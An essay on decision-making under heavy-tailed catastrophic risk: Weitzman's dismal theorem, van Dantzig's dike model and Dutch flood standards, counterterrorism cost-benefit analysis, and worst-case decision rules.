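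A cap on a physical quantity such as temperature limits the harm only if the worst outcome below the cap is tolerable. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) points out that the usual damage formulas leave some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at some attainable temperature, any positive probability of reaching that temperature makes expected utility minus infinity when eta is 1 or more.

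Millner also objects to the prior, noting that an equally standard rule for representing ignorance gives an exponential prior for s, which would remove the power-law tail. The willingness to pay would still be infinite in the normal example, because the weight on a large s would fall roughly as exp(−s) while the value of a certain unit would still grow as exp(eta² × s²/2). To make the average finite, the prior has to fall faster than that value grows, or rule out large values of s. Either choice requires information about extremes that the observations don't provide.

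Nordhaus also tests the tail against history. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^b when c is small, the density is proportional to c^(b − 1). Multiplying by the marginal value c^(−eta) gives c^(b − 1 − eta). The area under this curve near zero is infinite if b is less than or equal to eta, the degree of risk aversion, so a heavy tail alone is not enough to produce an infinite result.

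He estimated b from changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. The estimated exponent was 4.22 for all falls of at least 15% and 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, for falls of more than 70%. He took 3 as a representative exponent and concluded that willingness to pay would be infinite only if eta were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually observe.

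The eta required for an infinite expected loss should be 3. Nordhaus states his condition for the density's exponent but inserts the exponent he measured from the cumulative distribution, which is one larger. With the estimate for the worst disasters, the required eta drops to about 2.4, and Weitzman's value of 2 is within one standard error of that. The estimate is weak, because the periods overlap and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. The history still gives no positive evidence of a tail heavy enough for an infinite result at eta = 2, but the margin is much narrower than Nordhaus thought. These were also collapses of single countries, which could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, whereas a global collapse would leave no one to help.

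Weitzman (2009) answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He mainly replies that we can learn about the middle of a distribution from past data, but very little about its extremes, so anyone who assumes a thin tail should have to defend it. He also argues that a policymaker who finds a heavy-tailed and a thin-tailed model equally plausible should lean towards the heavy-tailed one, because the consequences of error are so unequal. He compares this to buying fire insurance when two experts disagree about whether a house needs it.

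The insurance argument works for finite expected losses, but it leads to too strong a conclusion when the heavy-tailed model gives an infinite one. Averaging that model with any other then also gives an infinite expected loss, whether the heavy-tailed model has a 50% or a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. Evidence for the thin tail would therefore have no effect unless it ruled out the heavy tail with certainty.

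### Can harm grow without limit?

The more direct reply is to reject a utility function that falls to minus infinity. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero but could be deflected for $10 trillion. Under the standard function with eta above 1, society should pay this even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He considers this unrealistic because societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them is extremely expensive, just as individuals tolerate small risks of death.

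The economist Robert Pindyck places an upper bound on marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption. Conte and Kelly report that in his 2011 analysis, willingness to pay then depends on quantities such as the chance of a disaster, the cost of reducing the risk and the degree of risk aversion. In some of his examples, it is higher for a thin-tailed distribution than for a heavy-tailed one. This can happen because more extreme outcomes get no extra weight once marginal utility reaches its maximum, and a thin-tailed distribution can put more probability on outcomes that are very bad but not extreme.

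Weitzman accepts that any such bound removes the infinity and agrees that nobody would really pay 100% of output, but he argues that the result then depends on the bound, which nobody knows how to set. Work by Stephen Newbold and Adam Daigneault, which Conte and Kelly summarize, partly supports him. People should pay 10% of consumption each year to eliminate all warming if consumption cannot fall below about 0.5% of its current level, and 99% if the floor is one ten-millionth of the current level.

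There is some reason to prefer the higher floor, however. People would die long before their consumption fell to a ten-millionth of today's level, so the lower floor adds a lot of harm for differences between states in which no one is alive. Much of the dependence on the floor therefore comes from applying the formula to consumption levels at which no one could live. Weitzman makes a fairer point when he notes that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. If it is unsuitable for catastrophes, those models may also misjudge them.

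Millner thinks the strongest reply to the theorem is to challenge its utility function. He proposes a function that adds a constant to consumption before calculating utility, which keeps utility and marginal utility finite when consumption is zero. For a plausible range of that constant, the tail has little effect on policy. But estimates of the constant vary, and Conte and Kelly note that some are negative, in which case the same problem would arise at a positive level of consumption.

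This makes the value of a catastrophe partly an ethical question. Millner shows that even if every individual has a bounded utility function, a common way of combining individual preferences can give society an unbounded one, dominated by the tiny minority who are most risk-averse. He also objects that the standard models judge outcomes by average welfare and ignore changes in population, which any real catastrophe would cause. He suggests using critical-level utilitarianism instead, which adds up the amounts by which people's welfare exceeds a fixed level. This gives catastrophes less weight, though someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad might see that as a defect.

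### From the first unit to a whole policy

The theorem concerns the value of the first small unit of consumption sent to the future. Larry Karp, and separately John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, argued that even if that value is infinite, we can infer little from it about how much consumption is worth sending in total.

Suppose today's consumption is 1 and people can transfer an amount t of it to the future with certainty. Future consumption can then never fall below t, so an extra unit in the future is worth at most t^(−eta), while an extra unit today is worth (1 − t)^(−eta). Once t passes one half, the unit today is worth more even if the future is certain to be as bad as possible, so nobody should transfer more than half of today's consumption. The best transfer is therefore finite, even though an extra unit transferred has unlimited value when t is zero.

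Millner replies that no climate policy can deliver a certain amount of consumption in every possible future. Policies reduce the probability of bad outcomes instead. He assumes that at high temperatures T, consumption falls in proportion to T^(−gamma) and the probability density of temperature falls in proportion to T^(−g). Expected utility is then finite only if

g > 1 + gamma × (eta − 1)

With gamma = 2, the value in Nordhaus's own model, and g = 2, which a simple model of climate feedbacks suggests, expected utility is finite only if eta is below 1.5. If eta is higher, a policy can still make expected utility finite by making the tail steep enough. If no policy can do that, expected utility is minus infinity whatever society spends.

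Real policies can also change over time. Nordhaus argued that society could change course after learning that warming was worse than expected. Weitzman doubted that this would be quick enough, because about 35% of the carbon dioxide added to the air remains after 100 years and 20% after 1,000. Conte and Kelly review later models in which people learn enough within a few decades to make such corrections possible. Learning does not make the tail thin in these models, but it can lower the total amount worth paying.

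### Why infinite losses rank nothing

Suppose the power law for international attacks had no upper limit, so that expected deaths were infinite. One measure would stop one attack in ten, regardless of size, and another would stop nine in ten. Expected deaths would still be infinite under either measure, just as they would be if the government did nothing. Comparing expected losses therefore could not show that the second measure is better, though it clearly is. The benefit of either measure would also be undefined, because it would be one infinite loss minus another.

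If a response to one threat carries its own small chance of unlimited harm, its expected loss is infinite too. Weitzman raises this possibility for nuclear power and climate engineering, both proposed as responses to global warming. An infinite expected loss is therefore no more a reason to act than to do nothing or to do the opposite.

As Millner recounts, Karl Menger showed in 1934 that any unbounded utility function permits a version of the St. Petersburg paradox, a game whose expected prize is infinite although nobody would pay a fortune to play. In a version with losses, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and loses 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each possible result adds 1 to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. Halving every loss would make the game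 better for the player but leave the expected loss infinite.

Expected utility can rank all possible gambles only if the utility function is bounded. Kenneth Arrow later showed that if the expected payoff is finite, utility can rise without limit as long as it is concave (each extra unit of consumption adds less than the one before) and has a lower bound. The standard function meets those conditions only when eta is below 1.

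We can sometimes compare options even when the expected loss is infinite. If two options leave the same part of the tail untouched, we can ignore that part and compare the rest. Nordhaus gives the example of asteroids so large that no policy could stop them. They may dominate the expected loss, but they should not affect the choice of policy. We can also cap the loss, compare the options, and see whether the ranking stays the same as the cap rises. For example, if stopping nine attacks in ten costs the same as stopping one in ten, it is the better option at every cap.

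When costs differ, raising the cap can lead to an absurd result. Millner considers the case in which expected utility is minus infinity under every policy, caps the temperature, finds the best policy, and then lets the cap rise without limit. If the best policy converges, it converges to sacrificing all present consumption. With eta at 1 or more, this would make utility minus infinity today, with certainty, to reduce the chance of the same outcome two centuries from now.

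## How much protection a heavy tail justifies

Premise 4 compares a measure's total cost with the total loss it avoids. This can show that the measure is better than nothing, but not how large it should be. A budget should grow only as long as the next euro removes more than a euro of expected loss. The total expected loss may be huge even when the next euro would remove almost none of it.

### Van Dantzig's dike calculation

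On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke Dutch dikes in 67 places, flooded more than 150,000 hectares and killed over 1,800 people. The government appointed a Delta Commission, and the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam advised it on how high the dikes should be. David van Dantzig set out the method in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956).

Engineers used to build dikes to withstand the highest flood observed so far, but the 1953 flood was far higher than any before it. Van Dantzig used probabilities instead. High tides at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 closely followed an exponential distribution, with no sign of an upper limit. The highest floods tended to lie above the fitted line, perhaps because a different type of storm had caused them. When the statisticians looked only at storms that followed similar tracks, the extra height needed to halve the exceedance probability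 rose from 21 to 25 cm.

Suppose that water below the top of the dike does no damage, and that water above it destroys everything in the area, at a cost V. The yearly chance of a flood is now p₀. If the tail is exponential with rate c, raising the dike by X metres cuts that chance to p₀e^(−cX). At a discount rate r, a fund of p₀Ve^(−cX)/r earns enough interest to cover the expected loss every year. Raising the dike costs a fixed sum F plus k per metre, so the aim is to minimise

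F + kX + p₀Ve^(−cX)/r

A small further increase costs k per metre and shrinks the necessary fund by cp₀Ve^(−cX)/r per metre. At the best height these two amounts are equal, which gives

X = (1/c) × ln[cp₀V/(rk)]

and leaves a yearly flood chance of

p = rk/(cV)

The original chance p₀ does not appear in the last formula, so the risk worth leaving depends only on the damage, the discount rate, the cost of another metre and how fast the tail falls. An unsafe dike needs a bigger increase than a safe one to reach that level. The fixed cost F affects only whether the project is worth starting.

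Because X depends on the logarithm of V, large differences in the damage estimate change the height only moderately. Doubling V adds about 25 cm. Van Dantzig was reluctant to put a price on human life, so he doubled the material damage to allow for deaths and disruption. He thought the authorities, rather than scientists, should choose this factor.

He was also unsure of most of his other constants. When he used the least favourable realistic value for each, a form of maximin reasoning, the formula gave a dike height of 6.73 m, against the existing 4.25 m. He considered that combination too pessimistic and settled on about 6 m.

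Van Dantzig had doubts about using expected loss. It ignores how widely losses vary, and a country may face too few comparable risks for an average to be a good guide. People would also rather spend a million guilders on dikes than lose a million to a flood. These are reasons to multiply V by some factor and build higher, but the best height remains finite for any finite factor.

### The same dike with two different tails

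The formula assumes an exponential tail. An invented example shows what a heavier one changes. The land behind a dike has a 1% chance of flooding each year, a flood does €10 billion of damage, the discount rate is 4%, and each metre of dike height costs €50 million.

The tail above the dike's present top could be exponential with a rate of 3 per metre, close to the Dutch value. It could also be a power law with a = 3, with heights measured from 1 m below the top. Under the power law, raising the dike by X metres cuts the yearly chance to 0.01 × (1 + X)^(−3). Both tails have the same slope at the present top. Half a metre higher, the yearly chance is 0.22% under the exponential and 0.30% under the power law, a difference too small to detect in most records.

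The current expected loss is €100 million a year, which would take a fund of €2.5 billion to cover. Under either tail, the first small increase in height reduces the fund needed at a rate of €7.5 billion per metre, 150 times what the increase costs. The best height is where the ratio of savings to cost has fallen to 1, which means e^(3X) = 150 for the exponential and (1 + X)^4 = 150 for the power law.

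| | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| Best increase in height | 1.7 m | 2.5 m |
| Cost | €84 million | €125 million |
| Remaining chance of a flood | 1 in 15,000 a year | 1 in 4,300 a year |
| Value of one further metre | €16 million | €31 million |
| Best increase if damage is €100 billion | 2.4 m | 5.2 m |
| Remaining chance in that case | 1 in 150,000 a year | 1 in 24,000 a year |

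The heavier power-law tail justifies spending 50% more on protection than the exponential tail does, but the remaining risk is still three and a half times as high. Each extra metre of height divides the chance of a flood by 20 if the tail is exponential, but a metre above the best height for the power law only about halves it. That metre would cost €50 million and be worth €31 million, so it is better to accept the remaining risk.

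Comparing total cost with total benefit would give a very different answer. Raising the dike by 49 m would cost €2.45 billion and avoid almost all of the €2.5 billion expected loss, so it would pass the test in premise 4 under either tail, even though nearly all of the money would be wasted.

The best height stays finite even with a much heavier tail. With a = 1 and the same initial slope, the mean height of floods above the dike is infinite, but the best increase is 3.7 m. For power laws of this form, the best increase never exceeds about 4.7 m, whatever the exponent. The expected loss is also finite, because the damage stops at €10 billion however high the water rises. Van Dantzig noted that his method needs only the slope of the tail near the new top of the dike, but a short record provides little information about the slope at a height that floods reach once in thousands of years.

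The two possible mistakes in choosing a tail cost about the same. If planners build for the exponential and the power law is true, construction and expected damage together cost €31 million more than necessary. The opposite mistake costs €26 million. If planners consider the two tails equally likely, the best increase is about 2.1 m. This compromise is possible only because the expected loss is finite.

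### When to build

Van Dantzig also allowed for sinking land and a growing economy, which make each flood more expensive than the last. In his solution, the first dike heightening covers all future economic growth, and later ones only offset the sinking. The flood chance therefore returns to the same level after every project. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls this solution "both incomplete and wrong". It is inconsistent because anyone who applied the formula again at the second project would allow for growth again. It also does not address when to build.

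The basic form of Eijgenraam's solution keeps the expected yearly loss within a fixed band. As wealth and water levels rise, the expected loss climbs to the upper limit, and a project then brings it back to the lower one. Since a flood does more damage as wealth grows, the flood chance must fall over time to keep the expected loss in the band. The first increase in height is smaller than van Dantzig's because later projects add more.

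The right time to build is when the yearly reduction in expected losses first equals the yearly interest on the project's cost. For example, suppose a project costs €100 million, so interest at 4% is €4 million a year. It would cut expected losses by €3 million this year, and that saving grows by 5% a year. Because the saving grows faster than the 4% discount rate, its total present value over an endless future is infinite. Waiting about six years is still better, because building now would cost €4 million in interest to save €3 million in the first year.

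Growth rates like these are realistic. Eijgenraam puts the growth of expected losses along some Dutch rivers at 6 to 7% a year, compared with an official discount rate of 4% at the time. So even without a heavy tail, a project can have infinite net benefits and still not be worth building yet.

### The Dutch standards

According to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, the first Delta Commission's figures gave a best dike height for South Holland of 5.83 m, with a 1 in 125,000 chance of flooding each year. After political discussion, the Netherlands adopted a chance of 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to a height of about 5.0 m on the same figures. Fifty years later, Eijgenraam recalculated the case for Central Holland and agreed with van Dantzig that the chosen level of protection seemed too low.

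A later study extended Eijgenraam's model to all the larger areas behind Dutch dikes. Kind, in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, minimised the combined cost of dikes and expected floods, including deaths, injuries and damage to nature. Three of the results show why total damage alone is a poor guide:

| Area | Damage from a flood in 2050 | Cost of cutting the flood chance tenfold | Efficient standard |
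|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Central Holland, near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 1 in 13,700 a year |
| Betuwe, between the big rivers | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 1 in 2,700 a year |
| Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 8,700 a year |

A flood in the Betuwe would do more than ten times as much damage as one in Zutphen, but Zutphen should have the stricter standard because its dikes are so much cheaper to improve. Across all the areas, the efficient return period was about 38 times the ratio of flood damage to the cost of making a flood ten times less likely. Van Dantzig's simple formula gives 42 times at the study's discount rate of 5.5%.

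Kind's 80% intervals for these standards span a factor of five on average, so the interval around an estimate of 1 in 2,000 might run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Even so, the existing standards looked too low along the Rhine and Meuse and relatively high in many coastal areas. The results did not support the second Delta Committee's 2008 recommendation to make every standard at least ten times stricter.

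Kind also added a premium for risk aversion, since a flood can ruin a household. The premium was 8% of material damage if the government compensated three-quarters of the losses, and 41% if it compensated half. In the exponential example, adding 41% to the damage would raise the dike by only 11 cm.

The old Dutch legal standards gave the yearly chance that water would exceed the level a dike had to withstand. But a dike can fail before the water reaches its top, for instance when seepage washes away the soil beneath it. TU Delft reports that river dikes designed for a 1-in-1,250 water level often had a flood chance of around 1 in 100. Since 2017 the standards have therefore limited the chance of flooding itself. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* presents a revised version of van Dantzig's model and reports that the government accepted standards from this approach as part of its Delta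 Programme for 2015.

### When unlimited spending would follow

The argument for unlimited spending works if losses have no upper limit, the tail exponent is 1 or less, and the measure reduces the frequency of events of every size by the same percentage. Stopping each further 1% of events is then worth any finite price, so spending should stop only when no measure can reduce the frequency further. Weitzman's dismal theorem also implies unlimited willingness to pay, but that result depends on the value of consumption close to zero.

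The hardest condition to defend is that losses have no upper limit. For the international attacks of 1968 to 1997, with a = 0.93 and a limit of 8 billion deaths, expected deaths were about 2,800 a year worldwide. Stopping one attack in ten would save about 280 lives a year, worth $2.1 billion at $7.5 million per life. That is a large sum, but an ordinary budget could cover it.

The third condition matters just as much. Suppose the same power law has no limit, but a measure stops only attacks up to a certain size, as a dike stops floods. Extending protection from attacks with 1,000 deaths to those with 2,000 would save about 57 expected lives a year, and extending it from one million to two million would save about 92. If every doubling costs the same, protection is worth doubling forever. If each doubling costs twice as much as the one before, protection should stop at some finite attack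 size, even though the remaining expected loss is infinite.

### How many attacks must security prevent?

Terrorism has no equivalent of a dike with a known cost per metre, which is why Mueller and Stewart's cost-benefit test works backwards from the budget. In Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, the break-even rate is

attacks per year = yearly cost / (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

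They estimated that the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and assumed that this increase removed 45% of the risk. At $100 million of damage per successful bombing in Times Square, the extra spending would pay for itself only if terrorists would otherwise carry out at least 1,667 such attacks a year.

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, raised the loss from a Times Square bomb to $500 million and the share of risk removed to 50%, so the number fell to 300. The break-even rate is clearly sensitive to the assumed loss. Their later figures cover a wide range of attacks:

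| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed without any security | Attacks the extra spending must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 750 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 in 4 years | 3 in 8 years |
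| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 3 in 20 years | 3 in 40 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 3 in 100 years | 3 in 200 years |

They find the required numbers implausibly high and conclude that the increase was probably too large. That conclusion is convincing for attacks like those in Boston and London, but much less so for the last rows of the table, because a record of a few decades can't rule out an event that happens three times in a century.

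Considering each type of attack separately also gives the tail too little weight, because the same spending works against all of them. Suppose that without any security there would be one London-sized attack a year, one like 11 September every ten years, one nuclear bomb at a port every 50 years and one at Grand Central every 40 years. These rates are invented, and each is below its break-even point. The combined expected loss is $170 billion a year, so preventing half of it would save $85 billion, more than the $75 billion cost. If the Grand Central bomb came once a century instead, the saving would drop to about $48 billion, so whether the whole budget is justified depends on a frequency that nobody can measure.

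Mueller and Stewart reply convincingly that people who fear a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing nuclear attacks. A general budget can pass the test because of one extreme scenario even if most of the money does nothing about it. They are less convincing when they use insurance premiums as evidence. Insurers charged a median of $9,541 a year to cover a $303 million property against terrorism, from which they infer a yearly chance of attack below 1 in 30,000. But the government had agreed to help insurers with terrorism losses, so the premium may have left out much of the tail.

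Their method is most useful for judging single measures, because the same total budget can include both worthwhile and wasteful spending. The FBI's counterterrorism budget of about $3 billion would pay for itself if it removed 90% of the risk and if, without it, an attack on the scale of 11 September would happen once every 60 years. They accept that some people might find this plausible. Hardened cockpit doors also look worthwhile to them, but air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's programme and, in their view, add almost no safety.

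Some official methods have added probability and loss instead of multiplying them. Mueller and Stewart cite a Congressional Research Service finding that the Department of Homeland Security often scored a target's vulnerability and importance out of 80, scored the likelihood of attack out of 20, and added the two. A target with no chance of being attacked could therefore outrank one that terrorists were certain to attack.

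Mueller and Stewart sometimes rely on total harm themselves. Schneier (2018), in *John Mueller and Mark Stewart on the Risks of Terrorism*, quotes their view that it generally makes more sense to spend limited funds on "hazards that inflict far more damage". By that reasoning, the Betuwe would get a stricter flood standard than Zutphen. Even if bathtubs kill more Americans than terrorists do, moving money to bathroom safety makes sense only if the next dollar would save more lives there.

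### Attackers who choose other targets

Guarding one building can lead a terrorist to attack another, whereas a sea dike does not usually shift flooding elsewhere. Mueller and Stewart argue that a determined attacker would have little difficulty finding another target. They note that domestic plots against the American military have typically targeted recruiting offices in cities, which are far less secure than bases.

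Protecting a single site does less good if attackers can switch to another target. Suppose guards prevent an attack that would have killed 100 people, but there is an 80% chance that the attackers go somewhere else and kill 50. The guards then save 60 lives on average instead of 100. If the second target were as crowded as the first, they would save only 20. Protecting the few places where thousands could die may still be worthwhile, because it can make the tail lighter even if the number of attacks stays the same.

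Police work and intelligence are less exposed to this problem because they can stop a plot whatever its target. They come closest to meeting premise 5, which requires a measure to remove a fixed share of attacks of every size. If they do remove such a share, they also reduce the chance of a huge attack. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, the forecast chance of another attack as large as the one in New York depended more on the total number of attacks than on the choice of curve. Clauset and Woodard suggest that the regular pattern of attack sizes lets researchers estimate the chance of large attacks from the frequency of much smaller ones.

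Stopping small attacks may not prevent large ones. In the example with a = 1.4, suppose that the police stop half of all attacks that would kill between 10 and 100 people, but none of the larger ones. The number of attacks falls by 48%, but expected deaths fall by only 30%, and the chance of an attack like the one in New York stays the same. The number of foiled amateur plots may therefore greatly overstate how much the police have reduced expected losses.

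Prevention could also do better than the count suggests. In Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's mechanism, where plots grow more destructive with time, a is the plots' failure rate divided by their growth rate. If better policing raised the failure rate by 10%, a would rise from 1.4 to 1.54, and the share of attacks above the threshold that kill at least 2,749 people would fall from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 5,700. The mechanism is unproven, but if it is right, steady policing of long-running plots reduces the risk from the largest attacks most.

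### Several catastrophes at once

So far each budget has concerned one hazard. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider a society that faces several, each expensive enough to affect the whole economy. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless people prevent them. Preventing each one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. With risk aversion (eta) equal to 2, people would give up as much as 40% to avert either one alone, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

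Averting both is nevertheless a mistake, because welfare is −4.73 if people avert both, compared with −4.62 if they avert only one and −5.00 if they avert neither. Paying for the first project makes people poorer, so giving up another 35% hurts more. Averting the first catastrophe also makes people richer in the future, which lowers the value of averting the second. People would pay 60% to avert both, less than the 80% obtained by adding what they would pay to avert each one alone.

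In their full model, catastrophes arrive at random and can happen repeatedly. Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit B and the cost K of each project in units of utility, as proportions of the present level. The best set of projects is the one that maximises

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

When a society averts several catastrophes, the benefits add but the costs multiply, so once it has decided to avert one with benefit B₁, a second is worth averting only if its ratio of benefit to cost is more than 1 + B₁. Choosing projects one at a time, starting with the best, can also miss the best policy. In one example with three catastrophes, the first looks by far the most worthwhile to avert, but the best policy is to avert only the other two.

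They applied the rule to seven hazards, using rough and partly subjective estimates. Costs and willingness to pay are permanent shares of consumption:

| Hazard | Cost | Willingness to pay, eta = 2 | Avert? | Willingness to pay, eta = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe virus | 2% | 15.9% | yes | 30.9% | yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | no | 18.0% | yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | yes | 14.1% | yes |
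| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | yes | 7.9% | no |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | yes | 9.6% | yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | yes | 8.2% | no |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | no | 2.0% | no |

Each of the seven hazards passes the test on its own. Averting all of them would cost about 16% of consumption forever, and that is not the best policy in either case. Greater risk aversion raises the willingness to pay for every project but reduces the number worth undertaking, because it also makes the cost of each project more painful. It also shifts priority towards the climate catastrophe, which is unlikely in any given year but would be very severe.

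The problem does not arise for a few projects that are small relative to the economy, such as a dam that protects one area, so the dike calculation still holds. The problem can return when there are many small projects. If each costs 1.5% of consumption and people would pay 2% for it, they should stop after 17 projects when eta is 2, and after six when eta is 4.

The rule also works only if every expected loss is finite, so "catastrophes cannot be too fat-tailed". In the model, the fraction of consumption that survives a catastrophe follows a power distribution, and its exponent must be greater than eta − 1. The exponent for the climate catastrophe is 4, so if eta is 5 or more, expected welfare is not finite and the model cannot be used to choose which hazards to avert.

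## Rules that plan for the worst case

Cost-benefit calculations for dikes and counterterrorism need the probability of very large losses, and a record of 50 events can leave that probability uncertain by a factor of 10,000. Some decision rules need no probabilities and others need only a rough range, but these rules can lead to different choices even in a simple case.

Imagine a town that must choose its flood protection for the next 50 years. A moderate dike costs €50 million and holds back a large flood but not an extreme one. A very high dike costs €600 million and holds back both. Any flood that enters the town does €1 billion of damage. The town's total loss, in millions of euros, depends on the worst flood of the period:

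| | No large flood | Large flood | Extreme flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dike | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Moderate dike | 50 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Very high dike | 600 | 600 | 600 |

If the chance of a large flood is 20% and the chance of an extreme one is 1%, the expected loss is €210 million with no dike, €60 million with the moderate dike and €600 million with the very high one. The moderate dike is clearly best if officials trust the 1% estimate.

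### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses here are €1,000 million with no dike, €1,050 million with the moderate dike and €600 million with the very high dike, so under maximin the town should build the very high dike. This holds whether the chance of an extreme flood is one in two or one in a billion. Maximin also ranks the moderate dike below no dike, because in an extreme flood the town loses the cost of the dike as well as everything behind it.

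The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for principles of justice, but he didn't think it suited most decisions. He gave three conditions that make it reasonable:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care little about anything they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

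In *A core precautionary principle*, Gardiner (2006) uses these conditions to limit the precautionary principle, the idea that a threat of serious harm can justify precautions before science has established the danger. He adds that the threats must be realistic.

The town does not meet Gardiner's conditions. It has some idea of the probabilities, and it surely cares about the €550 million it would save by building the moderate dike instead of the very high one. Suppose the very high dike cost only €60 million, and an extreme flood would drown so many people that the total harm came to €10 billion. Ruling out a mass drowning would then cost only €10 million more than the moderate dike, and maximin would look sensible. But the very high dike would also have the lower expected loss if the chance of an extreme flood were above 0.1%. In cases like this, where Gardiner's conditions hold, the decision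 does not require a precise probability, so maximin and expected loss agree.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the central cases. It instead proposes a few precautionary practices drawn from navigation, and argues that we cannot rank them from weak to strong.

### The worst of several expected losses

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less drastic rule in 1989, known as maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker lists every probability distribution that seems plausible, calculates an option's expected utility under each, and judges the option by the lowest result. The best option is the one with the highest value of

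min E_P[u(f)], taken over all P in C

where f is the option, u is utility and C is the set of plausible distributions.

The rule explains a common preference that expected utility cannot. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. No single probability for the second urn justifies this, because at least one color must have a chance of 50% or more. But if people consider anything from 30 to 70 red balls plausible, the worst chance of winning from the second urn is 30% for either color, compared with 50% from the first.

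Suppose the town's hydrologists put the chance of a large flood between 10% and 30%, and the chance of an extreme one between 0.2% and 5%. The worst expected loss is €350 million with no dike, €100 million with the moderate dike and €600 million with the very high one. The moderate dike has the lowest worst expected loss, and this would remain true unless the hydrologists thought the chance of an extreme flood could exceed 55%.

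The result therefore depends on which distributions are in C. If the set contains only one, the rule is ordinary expected utility, and if it contains every possible distribution, the rule becomes maximin. Van Dantzig used similar reasoning when he based his dike calculation on the least favorable realistic constants.

The rule can also fail when the tail is heavy. If C includes even one distribution with an infinite mean, the rule cannot rank measures that leave the far tail in place, and a record of 50 attacks may not rule out such a distribution.

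In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) gives bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. Ordinary expected utility gives the chance p of doing better than the worst outcome a weight of p, but a cautious person might give it a weight of p². The moderate dike's 99% chance of avoiding €1 billion in damage then counts as 98%, so its expected loss of €60 million becomes a risk-weighted loss of €70 million. The very high dike becomes the better choice once the chance of an extreme flood passes 33%, compared with 55% under ordinary expected utility.

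How much weight to give bad outcomes is partly a matter of taste. Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes we don't know, such as future generations, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. That assumption justifies expensive action against even a fairly small risk of climate disaster, but the cost still counts. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this caution supports the precautionary principle better than the dislike of unknown probabilities that maxmin expected utility represents.

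### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 that people compare each outcome with the best they could have achieved. The regret of an option in a given situation is its loss minus the smallest loss any option would have produced in that situation. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

In an extreme flood, the very high dike would have been the best choice, so the moderate dike's regret is 1,050 − 600, or €450 million. If no large flood comes, the town would have done best to build nothing, so the very high dike's regret is its entire cost. In millions of euros, the three rules compare as follows:

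| | Worst loss (maximin) | Worst expected loss (maxmin expected utility) | Greatest regret (minimax regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dike | 1,000 | 350 | 950 |
| Moderate dike | 1,050 | 100 | 450 |
| Very high dike | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Minimax regret requires no probabilities. It favors the moderate dike because regret includes wasted construction spending as well as flood damage. It would favor the very high dike if that dike cost less than €525 million.

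The weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose an engineer offers a €400 million relief channel that works only in extreme floods. With the channel, the town would lose €1,400 million in a large flood, a regret of €1,350 million, so it would never choose it. But the channel would be the cheapest option in an extreme flood. Adding it therefore raises the moderate dike's greatest regret to €650 million, while the very high dike's stays at €600 million. Under the rule, the town should now build the very high dike, although neither the dikes nor the river has changed.

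### Ruin through repeated exposure

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject cost-benefit analysis for risks of ruin. They use "ruin" to mean a loss that allows no recovery, such as a gambler losing everything or a species going extinct. Anyone who accepts a small risk of ruin once has the same reason to accept it again. If the yearly chance stays constant, ruin becomes almost certain over enough years, however small that chance is. A 1% yearly chance, like that of a 100-year flood, becomes 63% over a century and 99.3% over 500 years.

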